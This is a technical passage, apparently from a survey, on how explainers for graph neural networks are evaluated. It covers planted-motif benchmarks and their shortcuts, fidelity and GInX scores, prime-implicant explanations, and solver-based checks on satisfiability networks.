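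The design avoids some of the pitfalls. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) scores only nodes with a unique shortest path, as Faber and colleagues suggest. Deleting any edge of that path increases the distance, so the evidence is not redundant. Guessing is also harder. In He and Mishne's version, each possible edge among 1,000 nodes has a 0.004 probability of being present, so a node has about four incoming edges. If exactly one of them comes from an infected node, picking an edge at random is correct about a quarter of the time, and longer paths are harder to guess.

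The bias pitfall remains for the last class, which groups all nodes at distance five or more because a network with four rounds of message passing cannot distinguish those distances. The evidence for this class is the absence of a short path, which no explanation subgraph can contain.

Other datasets with the same name pose different tasks. In *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), sick nodes infect their neighbours in one step, unless the neighbour is immune or the edge represents a virtual relationship. The documentation of PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.datasets.InfectionDataset* credits that paper, although the task in that dataset is to predict the length of a shortest path.

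*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) simulates an infection that spreads at random from 2% of the nodes and treats the recorded infection chains as the correct explanations. Suppose two initial carriers both have an edge to a healthy node. The simulation may record a chain from only one of them, but the network receives only the starting graph, which does not show which one. An explainer that credited both carriers could be faithful to the network and still score lower.

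The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* runs the saturation benchmark on networks with a single round of message passing. The benchmark tests two difficulties, one of which is negative evidence, or evidence that counts against the prediction. In the earlier test with red and blue neighbours, GNNExplainer gave low weights to both negative evidence and irrelevant neighbours.

The other difficulty is saturation, which occurs when a probability is so close to 1 that removing one piece of evidence hardly changes it. Suppose a sigmoid turns the number of red neighbours minus the number of blue ones into the probability of "more red". With one red neighbour and no blue ones, removing the red neighbour lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.50. With five red neighbours and no blue ones, removing one lowers it only from 0.993 to 0.982, although the network uses all five in the same way.

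The community benchmark uses groups of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the graph. The evidence that a node belongs to such a group can be spread over many edges, so a small motif would poorly represent the right explanation.

Faber and colleagues tested several gradient-based methods and two graph-specific explainers, GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer. PGMExplainer fits a simpler probabilistic model to the network's behaviour. According to Chaszczewicz, the two graph-specific explainers did not perform well, the gradient-based methods had mixed results, and no method succeeded on all three benchmarks. GNNExplainer's strong scores on house motifs therefore did not carry over to tasks with more carefully chosen answers. Chaszczewicz does not list PGExplainer or SubgraphX among the methods tested, so these results provide little evidence about them.

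### Average degree in three common datasets

The average-degree rule for BA-2Motifs comes from *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024), which found that it also solves two other datasets. In BA2grid, where only one class contains a three-by-three grid, the average degree is at most 1.93 in one class and at least 2.20 in the other. In GridHouse, where one class contains both a grid and a house and the other only one of them, the corresponding limits are 2.30 and 2.34. The rule fails on their fourth dataset, HouseColors, because the label depends on the colours of the houses and the average degrees of the two classes cover the same range.

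Fontanesi and colleagues trained three architectures, and all three classified every graph correctly. Two are standard trained networks, the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) and a graph convolutional network (GC). The third, a Graph Echo State Network (GESN), passes messages repeatedly through one layer with fixed random weights.

They then ran integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM) on each network and compared the results with two possible answers, the planted motif and the set of nodes with more than three neighbours. These high-degree nodes raise the average degree. Each cell gives the ROC AUC against the motif, then against the high-degree nodes.

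| Dataset | Network | Integrated gradients | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 1.00 |
| BA2grid | GIN | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.82 |
| BA2grid | GC | 0.90 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.73 |
| BA-2Motifs | GESN | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | GIN | 1.00 / 0.41 | 0.91 / 0.81 |
| BA-2Motifs | GC | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.97 |
| GridHouse | GESN | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 1.00 |
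| GridHouse | GIN | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.85 |
| GridHouse | GC | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

For GESN, both methods matched the high-degree nodes almost perfectly on all three datasets. The motif scores alone, between 0.70 and 0.81, would have made the explanations look mediocre. On HouseColors, where the shortcut is not available, both methods scored at least 0.94 against the motif for every network.

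Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GIN and GC rely more on the motif than on high-degree nodes, but the evidence is mixed. CAM's explanations match the motif better than the high-degree nodes in five of the six cases, while those from integrated gradients match the high-degree nodes better in five of six. On BA-2Motifs, the results of both methods suggest that GC uses degree. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to integrated gradients' use of gradients, which favour nodes with many neighbours when the node features carry no information. If so, integrated gradients also provides weaker evidence about GESN, and the evidence that GESN uses the shortcut comes mainly from CAM.

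The second comparison excluded GNNExplainer because its scores against the motif were often close to those of random explanations. But the study's results call into question whether a low score against the motif means that an explainer has failed. On BA-2Motifs with GESN, GNNExplainer scored 0.37 against the motif, below the random explainer's 0.51. It may have failed, or it may have pointed to the high-degree nodes outside the motif. Comparing its explanations with those nodes would help to tell which.

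A more direct test would not use an explainer. It would start with a graph that has a cycle and add one edge to its base graph, which raises the average degree to 2.08 without creating a house. A network that uses the average degree should then predict "house".

### Explanations that stay the same when the network changes

The opposite error, rewarding an unfaithful explainer, is harder to catch because the explanation looks right. Zhao and Zhang (2022) point out in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* that several subgraphs may preserve the same prediction. They ran GNNExplainer twice on a network that had classified a film-review sentence as positive. One run returned "definitely win some hearts" and the other returned "win academy awards", although the sentence says the film will not win any.

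The same ambiguity can lead an explainer to return a motif even when the network relies on the base graph. For example, if a network trained on houses and cycles also responds to a house on its own, the house is enough to preserve the prediction.

*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) tests this with MixMotif, a dataset of motifs planted in different types of base graph. A parameter $\gamma$ controls how strongly the type of base graph is linked to the motif. At $\gamma = 0$ there is no link, so a network has to learn the motif. At $\gamma = 0.7$ the base graph also helps predict the label, so a network can learn to use it.

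PGExplainer gave similar explanations for the biased network, which was trained with the link, and the unbiased network, which was trained without it. Both sets of explanations largely agreed with the motifs, so PGExplainer would score well on a motif benchmark in either case. The explainers were tuned on the unbiased network and used with the same settings on the biased one, which may have contributed to this agreement by favoring the motif. The experiment also does not show how much each of the biased network's predictions depended on the base graph. Swapping the base graph while keeping the motif would measure this.

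### Graphs that a network associates with a class

Looking for the pattern that a network associates with a whole class is another way to check whether it learned the motif. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, generate a new graph that maximises

$$\phi_c(G) + \mu\,\cos\big(\psi(G),\ \bar\psi_c\big)$$

Here $\phi_c(G)$ is the network's score for class $c$ before the softmax, $\psi(G)$ is the vector the network computes for the whole graph, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average of these vectors over the training graphs in class $c$. The second term keeps the generated graph similar to real ones in the network's representation, and $\mu$ sets its weight. For a network that averages degrees, each additional edge would raise the "house" score, so the method could generate a graph with many edges and no recognisable house.

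Wang and Shen tested the method on four synthetic and real datasets. They report that the generated graphs had the intended structure when the network was ideal, and otherwise revealed flaws in how it makes decisions. A network may respond to only part of the motif, which works on the test set but causes errors on new graphs that contain that part without the rest. This may not show up in accuracy or the motif score, because every test graph contains the complete motif.

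They also argue that explainers of single predictions must fail when a network uses a bias term, while their method can diagnose the problem. The first claim is too strong, because an explainer could faithfully return an empty subgraph for the default class. That explanation would score poorly on the benchmark, and users could easily mistake it for a failure, so a pattern for each class is still more informative.

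### Larger motifs in GraphXAI

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network may use an entirely different rationale from the planted one. To address this, they developed ShapeGGen, which generates synthetic graphs designed to avoid redundant and trivial answers, and GraphXAI, a library for running the comparisons. A better generator makes shortcuts less likely, but it cannot guarantee that a network learns the planted rationale.

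GraphXAI therefore also measures unfaithfulness. It keeps the features that the explanation selects, runs the network again and computes

$$1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new class probabilities are from the original ones. The result is 0 if nothing changes. If the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.9 to 0.15 in a two-class task, the result is about 0.75.

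That is also roughly the average for eight explainers on graphs with planted houses. On graphs with planted triangles, unfaithfulness was about 60% lower, which implies an average of about 0.30. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that current explainers fail when the correct explanation is large. Their cut-off may account for part of the difference, because it keeps only the most important quarter of the nodes or edges. In a neighbourhood of 16 nodes, it would keep four nodes, which is enough for a triangle but not for a five-node house.

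SubgraphX was the most accurate and most faithful explainer on ShapeGGen's node-classification datasets, but gradient-based methods performed best on three molecular datasets. An explainer's rank on small planted shapes may therefore poorly predict its rank on formulas with large cores.

### When a planted motif is still useful

Planted motifs still provide an objective test that takes little effort and that different researchers can repeat. Tortorella (2025) recommends them as the ideal basis for checking whether explanations match the network's decisions. Motif scores may also correlate with the results of tests based on the network's output, in which case the scores would be a reasonable first filter.

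The standard procedure does not include a check that the trained network depends on the motif before the explainer is scored. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, includes such a check. It starts with nodes that the network misclassifies, adds edges called decoys that introduce a new correlation, and retrains the network. It then scores explanations by how many decoys they contain, but only for the nodes that the network now classifies correctly. The changed prediction is evidence that the network uses the decoys. However, retraining also changes the network in other ways, so it would be stronger evidence if deleting a node's decoys brought back the old mistake.

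The pitfalls suggest these checks for any planted answer:

- Simple statistics, such as the number of nodes or edges, do not predict the label.
- Damaging the planted answer changes the prediction, while equally large edits elsewhere do not.
- Changing the rest of the graph in ways that preserve the label leaves the prediction unchanged.
- If part of the planted answer is enough, or another answer is equally good, the scoring accepts it.
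- The explainer scores better than a rule that never runs the network, and its score falls on a network that uses something else.

Edits to the motif need to be compared with edits elsewhere in the graph. Deleting an edge from a house in BA-2Motifs lowers the average degree to 2, so even a network that uses only the average degree changes its answer to "cycle". Deleting any other edge has the same effect, so the changed answer does not show that the network uses the house. A better test is to delete the edge shared by the house's square and roof, which leaves a five-node cycle, and add an edge to the base graph to keep the average degree the same. A network that recognises the motifs should then switch to "cycle", while one that uses the average degree should still answer "house".

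When a network passes these checks, a low score for missing the motif is evidence against the explainer. A high score is also meaningful in that case, as long as simple rules do not score as well.

### An unsatisfiable core as the planted answer

Every edited formula is still either satisfiable or not, and a solver can compute which. A researcher can therefore measure whether the network is still accurate after an edit such as removing a clause. Planted houses lack this advantage, because a house with a missing edge may belong to neither class.

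The solver should first check that the planted core is the only minimal core, which takes one run per clause of the core. If the whole formula becomes satisfiable whenever a single clause of the planted core is deleted, every core must contain all of those clauses, so the planted core is the only minimal one. In the formula with clauses $c_1 = (x)$, $c_2 = (\neg x)$, $c_3 = (\neg x \lor y)$ and $c_4 = (\neg y)$, the planted core $\{c_1, c_2\}$ fails this check because the formula remains unsatisfiable without $c_2$.

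If a formula has several cores, any of them must count as correct. GraphXAI handles this by taking the highest Jaccard index over all valid answers. If $\{c_1, c_2\}$ and $\{c_1, c_3, c_4\}$ are both cores, an explainer that returns the second scores 1/4 against the first alone but 1 under this rule. Listing all the cores of a large formula can be impractical, so formulas with a unique core are easier to use.

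The next step is to check the network's prediction after removing a single clause. If the clause belongs to a unique core, the network should predict "satisfiable"; otherwise, it should still predict "unsatisfiable". A network that only counts clauses cannot pass both tests, because each removes one clause. Adding clauses that a known satisfying assignment already satisfies would further check the "satisfiable" predictions, because it changes the formula's size but not its label.

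Many formulas might fail because of the network's errors. If a network matched NeuroSAT's 73% accuracy on satisfiable formulas and its errors were independent, it would pass all the deletions for 39% of three-clause cores and 6% of nine-clause cores. A benchmark limited to the formulas that pass would therefore contain mostly small cores, and the results might not apply to larger ones.

Passing would justify using the core to identify which clauses affect the prediction, but, as with NeuroSAT, it would not show that the network detects a contradiction.

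### A shortest path as the planted answer

Whether a shortest path is a suitable explanation depends on what the network predicts. If the network predicts distances accurately, a unique shortest path is both necessary and sufficient for the prediction. Suppose the edge lengths are 0.3 for A–B, 0.4 for B–C and 0.9 for A–C. The shortest path from A to C is then A–B–C, with length 0.7. Deleting A–C leaves the distance at 0.7, while deleting either edge of the path raises it to 0.9. The network's output on these three edited graphs shows whether it depends on the path.

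For reachability, the shortest path is the wrong answer in this graph. Node C is still reachable through A–C after A–B is deleted, so the path is sufficient but not necessary. The scoring should accept any path from the source, or the benchmark should use only graphs where every route shares the edges it counts as correct.

The other control changes the edge lengths. Multiplying all lengths by 10 should multiply the distance by 10 and leave the predecessor and the reachability label unchanged. The network that judged reachability by distance could pass the deletion test and still fail this one.

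## Testing an explanation against the network itself

Researchers can also score an explanation without a planted answer by running the network on the explanation subgraph alone, which tests sufficiency, and on the graph without that subgraph, which tests necessity. This works for any trained network, even when nobody knows the right explanation, as with networks that build routes or judge formulas.

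### The fidelity scores

In GraphFramEx, Amara and colleagues turn the two edits into two scores. Let $f(G_i)$ be the network's prediction on the $i$-th of $N$ inputs and $S_i$ the explanation subgraph:

$$\mathrm{fid}_+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(G_i \setminus S_i) = f(G_i)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{fid}_- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(S_i) = f(G_i)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{fid}_+$ is the share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed, so a high value means the explanations are necessary. $\mathrm{fid}_-$ is the share that change when only the explanation remains, so a low value means they are sufficient. Other versions, such as the one used in the SubgraphX experiments, average the change in the predicted class's probability.

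The two scores combine into a weighted harmonic mean, which Amara and colleagues call the characterization score:

$$\frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \mathrm{fid}_-}}$$

Suppose an explainer explains 100 predictions. Removing the explanations from the inputs changes 40 predictions, and keeping only the explanations changes 10. Then $\mathrm{fid}_+ = 0.4$ and $1 - \mathrm{fid}_- = 0.9$, and the combined score, their harmonic mean with equal weights, is about 0.55. The ordinary average would be 0.65, but the harmonic mean is closer to the lower value.

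An explainer for whole-graph predictions could score above 0.55 by always returning the whole graph. The whole graph is always sufficient, and removing it leaves an empty graph, for which the network's prediction is always the same. If half the original predictions differ from that one, $\mathrm{fid}_+$ is 0.5 and the combined score is 0.67. This is a good reason to compare explanations of equal size, as Amara and colleagues do by keeping 10 edges.

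They tested twelve methods, including simple baselines, on ten real datasets for node classification. Most methods returned sufficient explanations, but only three reached a $\mathrm{fid}_+$ above 0.6 in any setting. These were saliency, which uses gradients; occlusion, which removes one edge at a time; and a rule that ranks edges by their distance from the target node without running the network. The distance rule scores well because deleting the nearest edges can cut a node off from its whole neighbourhood, which changes many predictions whatever the network has learned.

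### Predictions on unfamiliar graphs

Both scores rely on the assumption that a changed prediction reflects the missing evidence, but the network learned from complete graphs and may respond unpredictably to a fragment. For example, removing half the clauses from a NeuroSAT input leaves far fewer clauses per variable than in a typical training formula. NeuroSAT might then change its answer because of this lower ratio, not because of which clauses were removed.

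Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, give an example of this problem from molecule classification. They plotted the vectors that a trained network computed for whole molecules and for explanation subgraphs. The explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to the non-toxic molecules, and the network classified these fragments as non-toxic. The plots reduce many dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so they illustrate the objection but do not prove it.

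Sufficiency also produced odd rankings. On BA-2Motifs, random edge weights scored higher than the planted motif. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the best score went to the inverse of the correct mask, which selects every edge except the correct ones. Explanation size is probably part of the reason, because Amara and colleagues scored these baselines on their full masks, and a random mask or an inverted one preserves far more of the graph than a small motif does.

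A better test first removes the edges outside the known answer. If those edges are irrelevant, removing them should not change accuracy. But accuracy fell on both MUTAG and BA-HouseGrid, a dataset in which one class contains a grid and the other a house. Amara and colleagues attribute the fall to unfamiliar inputs. On BA-HouseGrid, the network might also rely on a statistic of the whole graph, such as the average degree, which Fontanesi and colleagues found to be enough to classify graphs in several similar datasets. In that case, removing edges from the base graph would remove evidence the network uses.

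### Fine-tuning after each removal

GInX-Eval lets the network adapt to the reduced graphs, an idea that researchers had earlier used for images. It removes the 10% of edges that an explainer ranks highest from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the network on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. It repeats this for larger shares of edges, up to 90%. The GInX score at a share $t$ is

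$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{accuracy}(t)$$

so a high score means that the removed edges contained information the network could not replace. A second score rewards explainers that rank the informative edges first:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\big)$$

If accuracy falls from 100% to 50% when the first tenth of the edges is removed, that fall contributes $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. If the same fall happens between 80% and 90% of edges removed, it contributes $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$.

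On BA-HouseGrid with fine-tuning, removing the planted motifs first caused a sharp drop in accuracy after 10% of the edges were removed, while removing the irrelevant edges first did not. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell in both cases. On MUTAG, removing 90% of the edges, starting with those in the known explanation, lowered accuracy by 0.25 without fine-tuning and by 0.18 with it. If fine-tuning corrects only for the network's unfamiliarity with graphs that are missing edges, then that unfamiliarity caused a little over a quarter of the 0.25 drop.

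The test is less useful for comparing explainers. On every dataset with a known answer except Benzene, removing random edges hurt the network about as much as removing the known answer. Random removal often damages the motif by chance. Removing 30% of the edges at random leaves a six-edge house intact only about 12% of the time. GNNExplainer performed about as well as random removal and the known answer, while integrated gradients and occlusion usually did worse. The results for PGExplainer are unclear, because the paper describes it as no better than random in one passage and as performing well in another.

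Fine-tuning also changes the network under study. Suppose the original network recognises a house by its triangle. If an explainer correctly returns the triangle and its edges are removed, the fine-tuned network can learn to use what remains of the square, and accuracy may not fall. The GInX score therefore measures whether the removed edges contain information about the label that the remaining edges lack, and the original network may have used different edges.

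The procedure would need a further change for satisfiability, because GInX-Eval keeps each graph's original label. Deleting clauses from an unsatisfiable formula can make it satisfiable, so fine-tuning would train the network to classify satisfiable formulas as unsatisfiable. A solver could correct the labels, but high accuracy on the relabelled formulas would show only that the network had adapted to them, not that the deleted clauses were unimportant.

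### Deleting a few edges at random

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) objects that retraining requires access to the network's internal parameters. Its corrected fidelity scores leave the network unchanged and make the edits smaller. They repeatedly delete a random subset $D$ of edges and average the change in the predicted class's probability:

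$$\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big|\,p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid G \setminus D)\,\big|\Big]$$

The necessity score draws the deleted edges $D$ from inside the explanation, and the sufficiency score draws them from outside it. If each edge has a 30% chance of deletion, testing the necessity of a six-edge house motif removes 1.8 edges on average, so the edited graph stays closer to the original than if all six were removed.

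Smaller edits also have drawbacks. If either of two edges in an explanation is enough for the prediction, the random test can miss their importance because it deletes both only 9% of the time. A small edit can also change the answer to a combinatorial problem, as in NeuroSAT's training pairs.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that adding irrelevant edges to an explanation doesn't change its corrected necessity score. Suppose only one edge in an explanation matters. The chance of deleting it is 30% whether the explanation has two edges or fifty, so both explanations get the same score. The ordinary $\mathrm{fid}_+$ has the same flaw, because it deletes the whole explanation at once. The paper proposes deleting a fixed number of edges instead. If the test always deletes one, it removes the important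 edge half the time from a two-edge explanation and 2% of the time from a fifty-edge one.

The two scores were compared on explanations from GSAT, a self-interpretable network, keeping either the top 30% or the top 90% of the edges. With the larger explanation, the corrected necessity score rose slightly from 18 to 21, while the fixed-number score fell from 54 to 34, penalising the added size as intended. The number of deletions has to be the same for every graph in the dataset, because a number that grew with the explanation would bring the flaw back.

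Azzolin and colleagues also prove that explanations can be faithful under one kind of edit and unfaithful under another, so a fidelity score means little unless its author specifies the edit. In one experiment, they measured sufficiency first by replacing everything outside the explanation with parts of another graph, then by only deleting edges outside it. GSAT scored lower than a network called LECI under the first edit (78 against 81) and higher under the second (84 against 82). These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, so the reversal alone is weak evidence, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

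Another approach is to make the network better at handling partial graphs. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains a surrogate network that can process the fractional edge weights explainers use. The surrogate should respond more sensibly to masks, but its explanations apply to the original network only to the extent that both networks make predictions the same way.

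### Agreement with planted motifs

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, used three datasets with known answers to test whether fidelity scores and motif scores rank explainers in the same order. If they did, researchers could use one in place of the other. Their fidelity score was the harmonic mean of the share of explanations that were necessary and the share that were sufficient, which is the same as GraphFramEx's combined score with equal weights.

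The four explainers were Tan and colleagues' method, CF², along with GNNExplainer, CF-GNNExplainer and Gem, which trains a second network to generate explanations. Each cell gives the F1 score against the known answer, followed by the combined fidelity score, both in percent.

| Explainer | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Filtered molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 60.1 / 55.9 | 68.1 / 74.8 | 68.9 / 82.7 |
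| CF-GNNExplainer | 56.8 / 53.2 | 59.1 / 48.4 | 47.4 / 13.9 |
| Gem | 64.2 / 56.5 | 57.2 / 46.0 | 54.7 / 79.6 |
| CF² | 66.6 / 72.1 | 75.7 / 90.1 | 72.6 / 98.7 |

The two scores rank the explainers identically on all three datasets. When Tan and colleagues used accuracy over all edges instead of F1, the rank correlation fell from 1 to 0.66 on BA-Shapes and the molecules.

Four explainers are too few for much confidence. They can appear in only 24 orders, so a perfect match on one dataset would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and three matches with the same explainers are not independent. CF² also optimises necessity and sufficiency directly, so its lead in fidelity is unsurprising. On Tree-Cycles, every explanation from all four explainers passed the necessity test, so the necessity half of the score did not distinguish them.

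The agreement also comes from cases where the planted answer is likely to be right. The networks for the three datasets were about 98% accurate. Tan and colleagues kept only molecules whose label matched the presence or absence of one chemical group, a benzene ring with NO₂ attached. They removed 1,953 mutagenic molecules without the group and 83 harmless ones with it. The objection to planted motifs concerns networks that are accurate for another reason, such as a shortcut, and the study did not include a network known to use one.

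The average-degree shortcut on BA-2Motifs shows that both scores can support the same wrong explanation. A network using this shortcut answers "house" when the average degree exceeds 2.04 and "cycle" otherwise. If each test drops nodes left without edges, the house alone has five nodes and six edges, an average degree of 2.4, so the network answers "house". Removing the house's edges leaves 20 edges on 21 nodes, an average of 1.9, so it answers "cycle". The house is therefore both sufficient and necessary, although the network never detects houses. No smaller subgraph is sufficient, because an average above 2.04 requires more edges than nodes, and only subgraphs containing the entire house have that.

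The corrected sufficiency score would usually expose this shortcut. Deleting random edges outside the house tends to break the base graph into several pieces, which lowers the average degree to 2 or less and changes the network's answer to "cycle". A network that detected houses would keep its answer. So fidelity measured with varied edits can help answer the objection, but agreement between ordinary fidelity and motif scores does not.

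The GraphFramEx results are another reason for caution. Personalised PageRank scored highest on the synthetic benchmarks for both combined fidelity and motif accuracy, even though it never runs the network. On real datasets, saliency had the best combined score, but it was one of the least accurate methods on every synthetic dataset.

### Sufficient explanations that reveal too little

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) call the smallest subgraph that preserves a prediction a trivial explanation. They prove that, assuming perfect accuracy and masks of only zeros and ones, several self-interpretable networks minimise their training loss if and only if their explanations are trivial. The theorem does not cover GNNExplainer, although that method's loss favours similar explanations.

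Suppose one rule accepts a graph if it has at least one edge, and another accepts it if every node has an edge. Both rules accept the path A–B–C and the edge A–B on its own, so A–B is a trivial explanation for either rule's decision on the path. Azzolin and colleagues prove that these two rules have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree. Trivial explanations for those graphs therefore can't show which of the two rules a network follows.

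Trivial explanations of a rejection can be even less helpful. If A and B share an edge and C has no edges, the second rule rejects the graph because of C. But the rule also rejects node A by itself, so A is as good a trivial explanation as C.

A prime-implicant explanation must meet a stricter condition. The prediction must hold for the subgraph $R$ and every subgraph between $R$ and the full graph, and no smaller part of $R$ may have this property. For the first rule, A–B still qualifies, because adding more of the graph cannot remove the edge. For the second rule, A–B fails, because adding C without its edge leaves C isolated. The prime-implicant explanation for the second rule is therefore the whole row, so the two rules get different explanations.

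Establishing this guarantee takes a lot of computation, because even 20 edges outside the explanation can be included or omitted in about a million ways. Azzolin and colleagues note that finding these explanations is intractable in general and that they can be very large. The corrected sufficiency score approximates the guarantee with less computation by sampling from the same intermediate graphs, but it can miss a rare combination of edges that changes the prediction.

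For rules that accept a graph because it contains a motif, trivial explanations are always prime implicants. Motif benchmarks therefore don't expose the weakness of trivial explanations if the network follows the motif rule. For the network that uses the average degree, the house is a trivial explanation but not a prime implicant, because the network classifies some intermediate subgraphs as "cycle".

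Detecting unsatisfiability resembles the motif tasks, because adding clauses to an unsatisfiable core cannot make it satisfiable. For an accurate network, every minimal core is therefore a prime-implicant explanation of "unsatisfiable". The stricter condition does not help explain "satisfiable", because the empty set of clauses still meets it.

A prime implicant can still be unnecessary, for example if the network only checks for at least one edge and the graph has several. Its necessity is then 0, and so is any harmonic mean of necessity and sufficiency. A low combined score can therefore result from redundant evidence in the graph rather than a mistake by the explainer.

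Demanding perfect faithfulness can make an explanation uninformative. Azzolin and colleagues consider injective networks, which give different vectors to nodes with different neighbourhoods. In such a network, every edge within reach affects the output at least slightly. Perfect faithfulness requires that no change outside the explanation affects the output and that every change inside it does. The only explanation that meets both requirements is the node's whole neighbourhood, or the whole graph for a graph-level prediction, whatever the network has learned.

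A useful explanation for an injective network therefore needs some tolerance for small changes. Networks with a minimum aggregator are not injective, so a small explanation can meet both conditions under edge deletions. For example, a unique shortest path meets them for an exact Bellman-Ford network.

### Explanations that change when someone repeats them

Another test runs an explainer on its own explanation. If the subgraph contains the evidence for the prediction, the second explanation should resemble the first. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on four self-interpretable networks. When the networks processed their own masked graphs, some edges got very different weights.

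The cause is message passing. These networks score an edge from the vectors at its two ends, and masking the surrounding edges changes those vectors. On BA-2Motifs, the scores of motif edges stayed fairly stable, while those of some other edges changed a lot. Tai and colleagues suggest that the networks learn a stable signal for the edges they use and score many others mainly by their surroundings. The highest size penalty disrupted this pattern. Accuracy fell from about 95% to 81%, and the scores of motif edges also came to depend on their surroundings.

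They use the instability to correct the first explanation. If an edge's weight is $m^{(1)}$ in the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, its new weight is

$$\max\Big(0,\ \big(1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|\big)\,m^{(1)}\Big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that goes from 0.9 to 0.4 drops to 0.45, while one that stays at 0.8 keeps its weight and now ranks higher. The correction raised ROC AUC against the known answers in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only 4–6% to the computation. Its effect on fidelity was mixed. Since the clearest gains are in agreement with known answers, they are open to the same objection as other motif scores.

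The study did not cover post-hoc explainers, but PGExplainer also scores edges from the vectors of the nodes they connect, so its explanations could change for the same reason. A useful version of the test would use formulas. If the input is a minimal unsatisfiable core, and the network classifies it and every subset of its clauses correctly, the only sufficient set of clauses is the entire input. An explainer that returned fewer clauses would be wrong, and showing this would not require a planted answer. Passing would be weaker evidence, because an explainer that always returned the entire input would also pass.

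Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested the stability of GNNExplainer on a simple problem. They trained networks to distinguish Barabási–Albert graphs from Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which edges join random pairs of nodes. All the graphs had 300 nodes and similar numbers of edges. The node features were degree, the average degree of a node's neighbours, clustering (how often those neighbours are connected to each other), and core number, which measures how densely connected a node's part of the graph is.

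All the GNNs classified every graph correctly, but GNNExplainer's feature masks varied with the architecture, number of layers, vector size and random seed. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to be the most important feature, because the two graph types differ mainly in their degree distributions, but neighbour degree and core number often ranked as high or higher. Only clustering matched expectations, with consistently low importance. The masks also varied in a second experiment on randomly rewired versions of four real networks, where accuracy was again perfect.

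The surprising ranking may be correct. The networks average their node vectors, and the average degree is nearly the same in both types of graph, but the average neighbour degree is higher in Barabási–Albert graphs because many nodes have an edge to a hub. Core number is also informative. If each new node is added with three edges, as the study's settings suggest, nearly all nodes in a Barabási–Albert graph have core number 3, whereas core numbers vary in the other type. A network could reasonably rely on either feature, so the mismatch with theory is weak evidence against GNNExplainer.

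The variation between seeds is also hard to interpret, because changing the seed produced a different trained network. Two networks can solve the same task in different ways, in which case their explanations should differ. Rerunning GNNExplainer on one fixed network would isolate the variation caused by the explainer. The study also measured only feature masks, so it provides little evidence about the stability of subgraphs.

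### What solvers and known networks can check

An exact solver helps interpret a deletion test because it can label every edited formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Suppose a network has correctly classified a formula as unsatisfiable, and we delete the clauses in the explanation. The solver and the network can then give four combinations of answers for the edited formula.

| Solver's answer after deletion | Network's answer | What it suggests |
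|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | The clauses matter to the task and affect the network |
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The clauses matter to the task, but the network did not respond to losing them |
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | The network made a new mistake, perhaps because the input is unfamiliar |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The clauses are not necessary for the label or the prediction |

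An ordinary $\mathrm{fid}_+$ score counts the first and third rows as equal successes, but a solver can distinguish them. A researcher could also use the solver to measure how unfamiliar the edited formulas are to the network, which would address Faber and colleagues' concern about unfamiliar inputs. The researcher would delete random clauses from many formulas, label the results with the solver, and calculate the network's accuracy on them. If that accuracy stays close to the accuracy on complete formulas, unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain most changed predictions.

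The solver cannot show how the network reached its answer, so the first row does not indicate whether the network searches for assignments or for contradictions. In routing, a solver can calculate how much longer a tour becomes if the vehicle visits another customer first, but the network may have chosen its customer for an unrelated reason, such as POMO's tendency to move clockwise.

To check an explainer's claims about a network, researchers need a network whose computation they already know. The hand-written networks in *Mind The Gap* are one example, and MINAR's ten-connection Bellman-Ford circuit comes close for a trained network. Researchers can calculate which input edges affect each output and compare the explainer's answer with the result. The correct explanation is then derived from the network rather than from how the dataset was built.

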